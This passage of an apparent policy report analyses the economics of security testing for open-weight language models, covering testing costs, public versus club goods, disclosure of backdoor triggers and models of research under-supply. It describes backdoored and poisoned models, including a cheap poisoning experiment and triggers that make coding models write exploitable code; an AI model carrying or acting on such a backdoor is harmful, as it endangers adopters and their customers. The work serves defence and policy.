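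Frequent releases shorten the useful life of a test. Coinbase named GLM 5.2 as one of its default models in June 2026, and by October Revolut was using GLM 5.3. A tampering evaluation that takes 720 days on one pair of servers would be obsolete long before it finished. Ten pairs could complete it in 72 days, but an adopter would still have to decide whether to wait for the results.

An adopter that holds the weights can at least choose when to change models. A bank, for example, could keep a tested version for a year, though it would miss improvements. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. Members valued local models partly because closed providers sometimes changed theirs without notice and broke users' work. But Lee and colleagues also cite earlier research on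 Hugging Face, which found that users tend to switch as soon as a better model appears.

### Little reason to look

Most organisations have never knowingly suffered a large loss from a cyber attack. DSIT found that among UK businesses that identified a breach or attack, the median perceived cost of the most disruptive one was £0. Even at the 95th percentile it was £4,000, or £10,000 for medium and large businesses. These figures mostly describe phishing and are weak evidence of how dangerous a backdoored model would be. They also leave out unnoticed attacks, and a good backdoor would be hard to notice. But they help explain why a manager might not prioritise model testing.

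Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Semgrep sells security tools, so this admission runs somewhat against its interests. The hidden text that reached DeepSeek's R1 is arguably a counterexample, though adopters were not its target. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety, because so few people look for them and the detectors miss some backdoors.

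Whether a test is worth buying depends partly on the size of the possible loss. Let p be the probability that a model has a flaw that would cause a loss of L, and d the probability that testing would catch it in time. A test costing C pays for itself if p × d × L is greater than C. Suppose the fuller testing in the table, at $116,800, has a 50 per cent chance of catching the flaw. A start-up with $2 million at stake should pay for it only if p is above about 12 per cent. For a bank with $200 million at stake, the threshold is about 0.12 per cent. Nobody has a reliable estimate of p, so the start-up has an easy excuse to skip the test, and the bank's security team has trouble proving that the bank should pay for it.

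Commercial surveys suggest that managers do think this way. Kroll, a security consultancy, found that barriers to spending more on AI security included an unclear return on investment and a belief that current measures were enough. *Assessing AI deployment risks and security challenges* (Milburn, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of the 3,700 business and IT decision-makers surveyed by TrendAI, a security vendor, reported pressure to approve AI projects despite security concerns. In an example from ordinary software, an interviewee told DSIT that their company, a medium-sized wholesaler or retailer, bought a customer database that didn't support multi-factor authentication, even though the interviewee had raised the problem beforehand.

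### A hospital, a start-up, a bank and a host

A hospital's main obstacle is likely to be a lack of specialists. It has a strong reason to run a model on its own machines because patient data are sensitive, and a flaw in the model could harm patients. DSIT's interviews suggest that organisations in highly regulated sectors such as healthcare check their suppliers more formally than others do. But those checks depend on having a supplier to question, and a hospital that downloads free weights may have no contract with the developer. Its security staff may also have no experience of testing models.

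A start-up's engineers, by contrast, might know how to fine-tune a model and run a backdoor detector, but the 480 hours of fuller testing would occupy one of them for 12 weeks. In a company of ten, the $116,800 cost comes to $11,680 per employee. The start-up may also replace a model before earning anything from it, and it has less to lose than a bank.

A large bank can afford basic tests and probably the fuller ones as well. Revolut has roughly 2,000 engineers using its GLM models, so $116,800 would come to about $58 per engineer. But a large company that can afford checks may still not make them. DSIT found that only 48 per cent of large UK businesses formally reviewed the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers, and only 24 per cent looked further along the supply chain. A tampering evaluation would also require researchers whom few banks employ, and a bank might reasonably object to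 paying almost $2 million to investigate a model that its competitors use for free.

A cloud host has computing power, specialists and the model files. If it spreads a cost of $116,800 across 1,000 customers, each pays about $117. But basic tests at $18,900 each would cost $189 million for a catalogue of 10,000 models, so a host has to concentrate on popular models and use cheap automated scans for the rest. It also doesn't know what tools each customer will connect to a model.

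### Why each adopter repeats the work

Much of the cost of testing a model is fixed. The bank pays the same amount to scan a set of weights whether 20 or 2,000 of its employees use them, and another bank that scans the same file repeats the work. If 100 adopters each carried out the fuller testing, they would together spend about $11.7 million. Some repetition is useful because a second team may catch the first team's mistakes, but the hundredth identical scan would add almost nothing. Each adopter would still need to test its own tools, instructions and fine-tuned copies.

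Organisations struggle to share test results because there is no accepted standard for what a test should include. If one bank announces that a model passed, a second bank needs to know which version the first tested, how many questions it asked, what counted as a failure and whether it looked for backdoors. Without these details, a pass could mean anything from an afternoon of trial questions to months of research. The second bank might also be using a quantised copy that behaves differently.

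A survey by HackerOne, which sells security testing, shows how loosely companies talk about testing. IT Brief New Zealand reports that 89 per cent of organisations lacked comprehensive testing for AI systems, yet two-thirds of the more than 300 security leaders surveyed formally tested at least 61 per cent of theirs. Both can be true if much formal testing isn't comprehensive. HackerOne also announced a 28-point "AI Security Gap", which appears to be the 94 per cent of organisations that ran more AI systems than a year earlier minus the two-thirds that tested most of theirs. The two numbers measure different things, so the difference between them has no clear meaning.

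Ordinary cyber security offers some evidence that buyers use a standard when they have one. Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed certificate covering five basic technical controls. DSIT found that the share of large businesses requiring suppliers to hold it rose from 10 to 26 per cent in a year, although only 155 large businesses took part in the latest survey. One charity told DSIT's interviewers that cyber insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without the certificate. A large travel company wanted the government to set a standard framework for AI, and a small business said it would want an AI product to have something like an accountant's qualification before giving it access to the business's spreadsheets.

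### What adopters rely on instead

Many adopters rely on the developer's reputation instead of testing. A well-known developer has a lot to lose if someone finds that it planted a backdoor, and it probably has better security than an anonymous uploader. Reputation is weaker evidence that the training data wasn't poisoned or that nobody else has modified the adopter's copy.

Where people download a model also affects how much they trust it. Lee and colleagues quote an r/LocalLLaMA member who contrasted code and data from trusted sources such as Hugging Face and GitHub with "things from a random torrent". This trust is partly justified, because a large host can remove known malware and identify the account that uploaded a file. But all the flagged models that Nguyen and Le studied were on Hugging Face. Flagging a model protects adopters only if they read the warning or the host blocks the download.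 Malware scans also can't find a backdoor in the weights.

Leaderboards rank models by their scores on standard tasks. They can help a bank choose a model that writes good code, but a backdoored model can score just as well if the tasks don't contain its trigger. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes how an attacker could publish a fine-tuned model that performs very well and hides a targeted backdoor. A high score might help the attacker by attracting more users. Semgrep points out that developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks.

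Download counts show that a model is popular. If thousands of people use a model, someone will probably notice that it crashes or gives absurd answers, but ordinary use is unlikely to reveal a rare trigger. A high count may also reflect many adopters who each assumed that someone else had checked.

Lee and colleagues read 134 r/LocalLLaMA posts and their comments, dating from March 2023 to January 2025. They describe an "evaluation gap" in which volunteers released quantised models without standard tests, so users couldn't tell how much quality the smaller copies had lost. Members responded by pooling measurements of models stored at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits per weight. They also challenged selective benchmark results and reported models that failed their own tests. Volunteers can evidently share testing when each person can contribute a small piece, but these efforts concerned quality and speed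 rather than security. Some members insisted that an open-source model must come with its training data and code. Others cared mainly about what they could do with the weights, and one of them called the source of language models "economically useless". This evidence comes from hobbyists on a forum, whose needs differ from those of hospitals and banks.

### Could large adopters and hosts test for everyone?

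Not every adopter needs to test the models it uses. Most people who use encryption have never checked the mathematics, and they benefit from the work of the few who have. If large banks and hosting companies tested popular models thoroughly, hospitals and start-ups could use the results. Many smaller companies already rely on outside specialists for security. DSIT found that 64 per cent of small and 70 per cent of medium UK businesses had an external cyber security provider. Some of these providers run penetration tests and fix vulnerabilities for their customers.

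For this to work with open-weight models, the tester would have to identify the exact file it tested, preferably by publishing the file's hash, and describe its methods well enough for others to judge them. It would have to repeat the work for important new versions and widely used quantised copies. It would also have to publish bad results. A host that earns money whenever customers run a model has some reason to keep quiet about a flaw, although it also has a reputation to protect. A bank might worry that disclosing a flaw would reveal which model it uses before it has had time to replace it.

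Small adopters would also need to receive the results and act on them. The World Economic Forum found that 49 per cent of employers with more than 100,000 staff had deepened their engagement with government agencies or information-sharing groups in response to geopolitical tensions, compared with 26 per cent of those with 1,000 or fewer. If large companies share their findings only within such groups, many hospitals and start-ups will never see them. A company that hosts a model can respond to a bad result on its customers' behalf, but an organisation that runs the weights itself would first have to hear about the flaw.

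## Which parts of the research are public goods and which can be sold?

Whether a bank's tests can help a hospital depends on what the tests produce and whether the bank publishes it. The table shows, for eight outputs of security research, whether one party's use leaves less for others and whether the producer can exclude people who don't pay. An output with both properties is a private good. A threat feed is a regular supply of warnings about new attacks and malicious files.

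| Output | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the producer keep out non-payers? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published detection method | No, though attackers can study it too | No | Public good |
| Published finding about one widely used model | No | No | Public good |
| Open scanning software | No, apart from the maintainers' time | No | Public good |
| Published benchmark | Gradually, as developers train on the questions | No | Public good that wears out |
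| Confidential audit | Not the report, but the auditors' time | Yes, by contract | Club good |
| Paid threat feed | No | Yes, by subscription | Club good |
| An expert's time | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |

A detection method and a working scanner are different products even when both are free. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacking and defending language models and found that 36 per cent came without usable code. An adopter can read such a paper for free but has to pay a programmer to rebuild the tool. Free software also depends on a scarce resource, its maintainers' time, and any user can take up some of it by sending a bug report.

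A benchmark's maker can keep some questions secret, so that developers can't train on them, and charge for a score. That turns the benchmark into a club good. Open weights make this easier because the maker can run the model on its own machines, so the secret questions never reach the developer.

How useful a confidential audit would be to others depends on what the auditors examined. If one bank has its system audited and another bank uses the same open-weight model, the second bank could learn a lot from the findings about the shared weights, but much less from the findings about the first bank's own tools and instructions.

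### Publishing is a choice

A scanner or report can be a public good or a club good, depending on whether its producer publishes it. Microsoft could have reserved its backdoor scanner for Foundry customers, but it published a paper explaining the method. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that progress depends on shared learning across the field. Microsoft also hosts open-weight models, so it benefits if customers trust them more.

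A contract gives a vendor a reason to do work that it couldn't otherwise charge for, but also a reason to withhold the results from anyone who hasn't paid. If 50 clients pay $20,000 each for a report on a GLM model, the vendor earns $1 million. Another copy would cost almost nothing to supply, yet a hospital with $5,000 to spend goes without unless the vendor offers it a lower price. The results rarely stay private forever, because clients talk, staff change jobs, and a vendor may publish an old finding to advertise its skill.

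One project can produce both kinds of good. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built on language models, publishes its method, its scoring rules and prompts with the most dangerous details removed. The full transcripts go only to reviewers and affected companies, in confidence, and everyone else is excluded for safety rather than to earn income. Reviewers can also receive a cryptographic commitment, a code that lets them check later that nobody has altered the restricted files.

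Experts' time and computing power are private goods even when their owner gives them away. If a university donates processor hours, the hours one laboratory uses are not available to another.

### A newly found backdoor

The decision to publish is hardest when attackers can use the finding. For example, a researcher might discover a phrase that makes a popular coding model write exploitable code. Such a backdoor can be cheap to make. Katie Paxton-Fear, a university lecturer who also works for Semgrep, put one into an open-weight model with ten poisoned training examples, in about an hour and for under $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Getting 1,000 organisations to adopt the poisoned copy would be much harder, but in this example they have, with 400 using it through hosts and 600 running it themselves.

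If the researcher publishes the trigger at once, every adopter can check its copy and replace it, and other researchers can look for similar flaws. But attackers who didn't know about the backdoor can also start using it. Lent and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers were using more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. Immediate publication mainly helps organisations whose staff see the notice that day and can change models quickly.

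Software security researchers often delay publishing the details of flaws they find. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and the details come out later, often on an agreed date. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says these practices often shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it, but argues that some must change for machine learning. Results vary even in ordinary software. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of 369 reports on JavaScript packages in which the median fix took 11 days. In another study, of 1,396 reports on Python packages, about 41 per cent of the vulnerabilities were fixed only after they became public.

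Delaying publication works best when a few companies run the vulnerable systems. In June 2025, researchers told 28 language-model providers about the attack described in *Whisper Leak* (2025) and waited until November to publish. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed defences. Other providers had declined to act or never replied.

### Why downloaded copies change the decision

Someone must distribute and deploy a patch as well as write it, according to the guide from CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosure. The developer of an open-weight model can't make adopters install a patch. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that many applications are built on a few base models, so one unresolved flaw can make many of them fail at once.

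There may also be no patch to distribute. Lent and colleagues explain that repairing a model can require retraining that costs too much, in which case the developer can only advise users on the risk. None of the 80 papers they examined reported any coordinated disclosure, perhaps partly because many of the researchers had attacked old models or ones they had trained themselves. Lent and colleagues consider it an open question how best to disclose a flaw in a model that nobody maintains.

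It is also hard to know whom to tell. The finder would normally contact the developer first, but if the developer planted the backdoor, a private report would only warn the culprit. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that organisations don't pass on the reports they receive by default. The finder therefore has to contact each affected party, using forms with 7 to 53 fields. The paper's own tool can send one report to several developers, coordinators and registries, but it can't reach the 600 organisations running their own copies of the model, because nobody has a list of them.

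Many companies learn about software flaws from CVE, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number. NVIDIA, which makes AI processors, argues that CVE numbers should usually go to the software that loads a model, not to the model itself. If the catalogue follows that rule, a company's usual alerts may not cover backdoored weights.

A rough calculation shows how this weakens the case for delay. It assumes that hosts replace the model for their 400 adopters 2 days after hearing about the backdoor, and that the other 600 adopters replace it 20 days after publication. An adopter-day is one adopter exposed for one day. If the researcher publishes immediately, new attackers and whoever planted the backdoor each have 400 × 2 + 600 × 20 = 12,800 adopter-days in which to use the trigger. If the researcher tells the hosts privately and publishes 30 days later, new attackers have 600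 × 20 = 12,000 adopter-days, only 6 per cent fewer. But the planter has 400 × 2 + 600 × 50 = 30,800, about 2.4 times as many as with immediate publication.

If 950 of the 1,000 adopters used hosts, the same delay would cut new attackers' adopter-days by about two-thirds, from 2,900 to 1,000, but raise the planter's by about half, from 2,900 to 4,400. Delay is also easier to defend when the flaw is accidental and no attacker has found it yet.

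The researcher could also name the unsafe versions but withhold the trigger. Adopters could switch to another model without knowing the trigger, and Lent and colleagues consider switching relatively easy in most cases. However, adopters would have to take the researcher's word that the backdoor exists, and a false accusation could ruin a developer. Attackers would also know which model to search for a trigger. Fine-tuned copies might carry the backdoor under other names and with different hashes, so the warning would not cover all of them.

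Selling the finding helps fewer adopters. If a security vendor buys it and has 50 subscribers among the 1,000 adopters, those 50 can switch quietly and the vendor earns its fees. The other 950 remain exposed to whoever planted the backdoor while the vendor keeps the finding secret. The secrecy makes them safer from new attackers for a while, but an attacker might subscribe under a false name or notice that 50 companies have dropped the same model. A criminal might also outbid the vendor, since secret access to the adopters' systems could be worth more than the fees for warning 50 of them.

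A developer can avoid much of this by having outsiders test a model before its release, when a flaw needs only one repair. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before Z.ai offered wider access and eventually published the weights. Z.ai staff helped write the framework, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct.

### AI safety as a global public good

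*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the public-good argument to AI safety as a whole, where countries as well as companies may free ride. The paper classes computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent as rival and excludable, but treats the knowledge safety research produces as often a public good, although intellectual property rights may restrict it for a time.

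Blomquist and colleagues' main reservation is what they call the "safety-capability paradox". Research that shows how a model works internally can help people supervise it, but it can also help them build a more powerful one, so competing states may refuse to share the research. Blomquist and colleagues think that monitoring tools, testing protocols and incident response plans can be separated from work on capabilities. They think it is much harder to separate reliability improvements and technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend.

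They also worry that the public-good label could discourage private investment, if others expect companies to give away what they paid to discover, and could weaken the accountability of leading developers. The paper sets out research questions instead of recommending policies, and its 16 authors don't necessarily agree with every point.

The paradox is less of a problem for most security research on open-weight models. A backdoor scanner, for example, doesn't make the scanned model more capable. The main conflict in this field is between helping defenders and helping attackers. A published tampering evaluation that records the easiest way to remove a model's safeguards also shows attackers how to remove them. The global part of the argument applies well here, since American companies run models developed in China and a finding published in either country could help users in both.

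Blomquist and colleagues also separate public goods according to how people's efforts combine. Some require only a single breakthrough, such as a reliable backdoor detector, which one laboratory could develop for everyone. Others, such as checking thousands of fine-tuned copies, depend on the total effort of many testers. Still others depend on the least protected participant. For example, a bank that replaces a backdoored model can remain exposed if its software supplier keeps using it. Adopters therefore benefit from a published warning only if they read it and act on it, whereas people benefit from clean air without doing anything.

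### The library and its guide

In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) describe AI models as "inert" without the computing power and engineering needed to run them. They illustrate the problem of access with a free library that grows so large that ordinary readers can't find a book without hiring a private guide. The books are still public goods, but their contents mostly reach people who can pay, so Tan and colleagues call the information an "impure public good". Similarly, Pesoli and colleagues point out that open weights replace API fees with spending on computing, engineering, maintenance, evaluation and validation.

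Microsoft's paper on its scanner, for example, is free, but running the scan and interpreting the result takes a specialist. A hospital that has the paper but no specialist is hardly any safer, and more papers of the same kind wouldn't change that.

But a guide can also write advice down. A public list of tested model versions, with their hashes and plain recommendations on which to avoid, would be as non-rival as the books, and a hospital's ordinary IT staff could use it. The hospital would still need to pay for advice about its own tools, data and fine-tuned copies. The analogy is a good reason to publish guidance that non-specialists can use, but it doesn't show that all guidance has to be scarce.

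### What the public-good argument covers

The public-goods argument applies to detection methods, scanning software and findings about widely used models, as long as whoever produces them publishes them. It also applies to public benchmarks, though someone has to keep replacing questions that no longer test models well. When a researcher finds a backdoor in a model that people are using, the case for public support is strongest for the warning, and the researcher may have good reason not to publish the trigger.

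The argument that markets under-supply research doesn't apply to an audit of one bank's own agent, because the bank gets most of the benefit and can pay for it. Subscriptions can fund a threat feed, so it doesn't have the same funding problem as free research, although excluding a hospital is wasteful when another copy costs almost nothing. Experts and processors may be scarce and expensive, but that doesn't make them public goods. A funder might still pay for them to produce a free scanner, but if the laboratory that builds it then reserves it for clients, the funder has paid for a club good.

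## Why would a market supply too little, and how large could the shortfall be?

The usual rule for how much of a public good to buy comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*, notes that Samuelson's original article of 1954 took up just two and a half pages. The rule is to keep spending until one more dollar brings one dollar of benefit, counting the benefits to everyone:

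MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB is each party's marginal benefit, the gain from slightly more of the good, and MC is the marginal cost of supplying it. A firm deciding how much to spend on a published scanner counts only its own gain, so it stops when its own MB equals MC, even though other firms would still gain from more.

### A hundred equal firms

Suppose 100 firms run the same open-weight model, and each gains 2√R thousand dollars when a total of R thousand dollars is spent on published research into the model's flaws. Because of the square root, each additional dollar of spending adds less benefit than the one before. The first $1 million is worth about $63,000 to each firm, while the tenth million is worth about $10,300.

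Each firm's marginal benefit is 1/√R, so the total for all 100 is 100/√R. Samuelson's condition sets this equal to 1, which gives R = 10,000, or $10 million. At that level the firms together gain $20 million, or $10 million after paying for the research.

A firm acting alone sets 1/√R equal to 1, which gives R = 1, or $1,000. This is also the whole group's total, because once one firm has spent $1,000, no other firm gains by adding more. Voluntary spending is therefore 0.01 per cent of the best amount, and the net gain is $199,000 instead of $10 million.

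The firms could agree to pay $100,000 each, and each would then get $200,000 of benefit. But a firm that stayed out while the other 99 paid would still get about $199,000 of benefit. It would save $100,000 and lose about $1,000 of benefit, so every firm has reason to stay out and let the others pay.

The shortfall also grows with the number of firms. With 10 firms, the best total would be $100,000, and with 1,000 it would be $1 billion, but voluntary spending would be $1,000 in both cases.

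### One firm with much more to gain

Adopters rarely benefit equally. Suppose one firm, perhaps a large host, gains 80√R and the other 99 together gain 120√R. The total is still 200√R, so the best amount to spend is still $10 million. The large firm's marginal benefit is 40/√R, so it spends $1.6 million, or 16 per cent of the best amount. The others pay nothing and get $4.8 million of benefit.

The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide some of it alone. Such a group can still end up with too little of the good, as this one does. But the loss is proportionally smaller than the shortfall in spending. The $1.6 million produces a net gain of $6.4 million for the group, 64 per cent of the possible $10 million, because it goes to the most useful research first.

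### How much depends on the assumed curve

The square root is an assumption, and other curves give very different results. If benefits grow in proportion to R^a, a firm that receives a share s of the total benefit spends s^(1/(1−a)) times the best amount. The table shows the result for several curves.

| Total benefit grows with | 100 equal firms spend | One firm with 40% of the benefit spends |
|---|---|---|
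| The logarithm of R | 1% of the best amount | 40% |
| The fourth root of R | 0.2% | 29% |
| The square root of R | 0.01% | 16% |
| R to the power ¾ | 0.000001% | 2.6% |

The shortfall is smallest when the first few projects achieve nearly everything, and largest when later projects are almost as useful as the first few. Some research is worthless until it is finished. If a scanner of this kind costs $1 million, a firm that gains $1.2 million from it will pay for all of it, and there is no shortfall. If no firm would gain more than $900,000, none will pay for it alone.

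*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that markets probably under-supply exploratory research, which has large upfront fixed costs and benefits that spread to others, as distinct from incremental work. A new way to find backdoors in very large models would probably count as exploratory, while adapting an existing scanner to the next GLM release would be incremental.

### Harm that adopters do not count

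The benefits counted so far go only to the firms themselves, but a bank's customers also lose when an attacker exploits a backdoor in its model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread across many people, come late or are hard to trace. Harm from a backdoor could be all three. A flaw that the model writes into a login routine might go unused for months, and a customer whose account is emptied is unlikely to learn which model wrote the code.

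Suppose the firms' customers gain as much from the research as the firms do. The total benefit doubles to 400√R, and the best amount rises to $40 million. Voluntary spending by the 100 equal firms stays at $1,000. Merging all 100 into one company would end free riding among them, but that company would still spend only $10 million.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models companies that deploy AI agents. Each company pays the full cost of checking its agents but bears only a fraction of the cost to society when they fail. The smaller that fraction, the less the company checks, and at zero it doesn't check at all. Weak liability laws and harms that are hard to trace lower the fraction.

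### Buyers who cannot recognise a secure model

Companies might supply more security if customers paid extra for it, but customers must be able to recognise it first. The economist George Akerlof explained this problem using used cars. *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) gives a version in which a town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which are which, but buyers don't. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only lemons remain for sale and the price falls to about $1,000. Anderson and Moore apply this to security software. A customer who can't tell a good antivirus product from a bad one has no reason to pay $20 rather than $10.

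Something similar could happen to hosts. Suppose one host spends $116,800 on the fuller testing described earlier and tries to recover the money from its customers. A competitor runs a few trial prompts, calls the same model "security tested" and charges less. If customers can't tell the difference, the careful host loses business. This is one reason Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argues that insecurity is due at least as much to perverse incentives as to missing technology.

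*Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that in security the sellers often know no more than the buyers. It cites a Forrester survey commissioned by Microsoft and RSA, in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. The objection also applies to open-weight models, since a developer that unknowingly trained on poisoned text cannot disclose a backdoor it does not know about. If it offered a warranty, as a used-car dealer who knows the car can, it would be guessing. Neither the buyer nor the seller has a reliable measure of the model's security, and producing one takes more research.

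Benchmarks could provide some of those measurements, but they have the same funding problem. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that companies use benchmark results to choose products and regulators use them to assess safety, but a benchmark's developers capture only part of that value. The paper also predicts that the problem will get worse as models improve, because it will cost more to write questions hard enough for each new model.

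### Giving the weights away

A company can charge more for access to a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, so they will pay higher fees for a model that causes fewer. The developer invests in safety only because of those fees, and it may invest too little because it must share the gains with its customers.

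The size of this effect depends on the developer's bargaining power, φ, which determines how much of the gain it keeps, and on ρ, which measures how well its safety training carries over to its customers' tasks. When customers pay by subscription and also do some safety work themselves, the developer invests roughly φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the amount that would maximise the industry's profit. If φ and ρ are both one half, it invests about a quarter of that amount.

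If the developer charges nothing, φ is effectively zero, and so is the developer's investment. This is an extrapolation, since Tsoy leaves open-weight models to future work. Tsoy's model also covers ordinary accidents rather than planted backdoors. In practice, φ is rarely quite zero. DeepSeek, for example, charges for using its models through its own API. But a customer who values a more secure DeepSeek model can get the same weights from another host, which limits what DeepSeek can charge for the extra security.

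However, Tsoy also finds that competing firms tend to invest more in their own safety than would maximise the industry's profit, partly because a firm with fewer accidents can take business from its rivals. This applies to work that benefits only the firm doing it. A bank may therefore have good commercial reasons to secure its own agent, but the same rivalry gives it a reason not to publish what it learns about a model that other banks use.

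Others reach similar conclusions without a formal model. Casper and colleagues describe private incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models as "currently limited", and add that the work is risky for researchers because any safeguard will withstand only so much tampering. Banerjee and Aarne compare a system's availability with its integrity, meaning its freedom from unauthorised changes. Companies work hard to prevent outages because they lose revenue at once, whereas a hidden change to a model may cost the developer nothing until someone finds it. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that developers also have a reputation to protect here, but they think market incentives alone are unlikely to fund the research. This is their judgement rather than a measurement, and their report is mainly about the most advanced models and US national security.

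### Does security depend on the best effort or the weakest?

In the examples so far, everyone's spending adds up to a single total. But as Blomquist and colleagues pointed out, some goods depend on the best single effort or on the weakest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* works out who contributes in each case and whether too little is supplied.

When security depends on everyone's combined effort, the party that gets the most benefit per dollar spent does all the work and everyone else free rides. The same happens when security depends only on the best single effort, and in both cases too little work gets done. The wrong party may also end up doing it. A bank might do the research itself because it has the most to lose, even though a university laboratory could do it for half the price. The bank can fix this second problem by hiring the laboratory.

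Research spending can fall if one firm commits to its contribution before the other decides. Suppose two firms gain 80√R and 70√R from a scanner project, where R is total spending and all amounts are in thousands of dollars. If they decide at the same time, the first firm spends $1.6 million and the second spends nothing. If the first firm can instead commit in advance to spending nothing, the second will spend $1.225 million. The first firm's benefit then falls from $3.2 million to $2.8 million, but it saves $1.6 million, so it is better off even though there is less research.

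The weakest-effort case can be much less troubling. Each party knows that effort beyond the lowest level is wasted, and that cutting its own effort lowers the result for itself too. Varian finds that when all parties are alike, they can choose the best level without outside help, however many there are. They could also all get stuck at a lower level, each waiting for the others to do more.

A shortfall arises when costs differ. Suppose 99 firms can each maintain a given standard of patching at a cost of $1 per unit, while a hospital pays $4. With the same square-root benefits as before, the hospital stops at one sixteenth of the level the firms would choose, and any patching the firms do beyond the hospital's level is wasted. The best common level is about 94 per cent of what the firms would choose. In this case, paying for the hospital's patching would help everyone more than paying for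 another scanner.

A shared scanner is closest to the best-effort case, because adopters can all use the best one and have little need for weaker ones. It also partly fits the total-effort case, because two scanners that look for different kinds of backdoors may together find more than either would alone. Varian's analysis predicts too little research in both cases.

Patching is different because the adopter gets most of the benefit. A bank with a backdoored model, for example, has little reason to wait for others before replacing it. Patching becomes a weakest-effort problem when systems are connected, as with the bank and its software supplier. If adopters are slow to patch, it is more likely because they haven't heard about the flaw, can't afford the staff or don't bear all of the harm.

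Varian also considers an attacker who responds to the defence. Each side weighs the cost of its effort against what it could gain or lose. If defence is more worthwhile to the defender than attack is to the attacker, the defender does just enough to make the attacker give up. If attack is more worthwhile, the defender has to do as much as it can and the attacks continue. A smooth benefit curve misses the point at which attackers give up. Research spending that brings them to that point could prevent far more harm than the same amount spent before it.

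### Does openness solve the problem?

Open weights make research much cheaper for outsiders, which is the best reason to doubt the shortage. A university can study a GLM model without Z.ai's permission, and anyone can check the university's results on the same weights. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring leading AI companies to release small open versions of their models, argues that such access lets independent researchers produce safety tools and benchmark data that developers can also use.

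Catalini and colleagues put this argument into a formula. Let S_firm be the expertise inside the developer that can check its model, and S_public the expertise everywhere else. The total available for checking is

S_total = S_firm + Ω × S_public

where Ω, between 0 and 1, measures openness. If a developer has 10 capable specialists and the rest of the world has 200, raising Ω from 0.05 to 0.5 increases the total from 20 to 110.

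Catalini and colleagues argue that openness helps in two ways. First, outsiders can attack the model, study its internal workings and test the developer's claims, which makes checking cheaper. Second, many organisations use the model in different industries and languages, so they find failures that a single company would miss. The researchers accept that openness may make the worst misuse more severe, but expect it to reduce average harm by speeding up the discovery and repair of flaws. They say it is an empirical question whether the benefits outweigh the harms, but expect the answer to favour openness because most users act in good faith.

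The argument gives a good reason to expect more research on open models than on closed ones, but not to expect enough. In the example of 100 equal firms, suppose openness cuts the cost of research by three quarters. Each firm now does best by buying 16 times as much research as before, but the best amount for the group also rises sixteenfold, so the firms still supply 0.01 per cent of it.

The formula also takes the outside experts' effort as given. Some will work out of curiosity, or for a degree or a job offer, which could produce a lot of research that adopters never pay for. But those motives draw people to some tasks more than others. A doctoral student may enjoy inventing a new detector but have little interest in running it on 500 quantised copies of last year's model.

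Wide use is also unlikely to reveal a rare trigger, and a company that finds something strange may not disclose it.

Publishing weights doesn't guarantee good conditions for research either. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise to leave good-faith researchers alone, and some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

Catalini and colleagues call checking an under-supplied public good, and they don't think openness alone is enough. They want governments to subsidise independent auditors and give academics computing power, and they think openness makes that money more effective.

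### Can reputation pay for it?

Security companies often publish research because it attracts customers. If a free report on a backdoor brings in enough consulting work, the company doesn't need to charge readers for it.

This could close much of the gap. Suppose the large firm in the earlier example sells security services, and publishing research brings it another 60√R of business taken from competitors. Its private gain rises from 80√R to 140√R, so it spends $4.9 million, almost half the best amount, instead of $1.6 million. If the extra business were worth 120√R, it would spend the full $10 million.

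Vendors get much more publicity for some results than for others, however. A vendor that finds a backdoor in a famous model will get headlines, but one that tests 40 versions and finds nothing probably won't, though adopters would find both results useful. Vendors also gain from alarming findings, and some of the surveys cited earlier show how loosely they can use numbers. Reputation is therefore more likely to motivate striking demonstrations than maintenance, repeat tests and reports of clean results.

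### Could public money make things worse?

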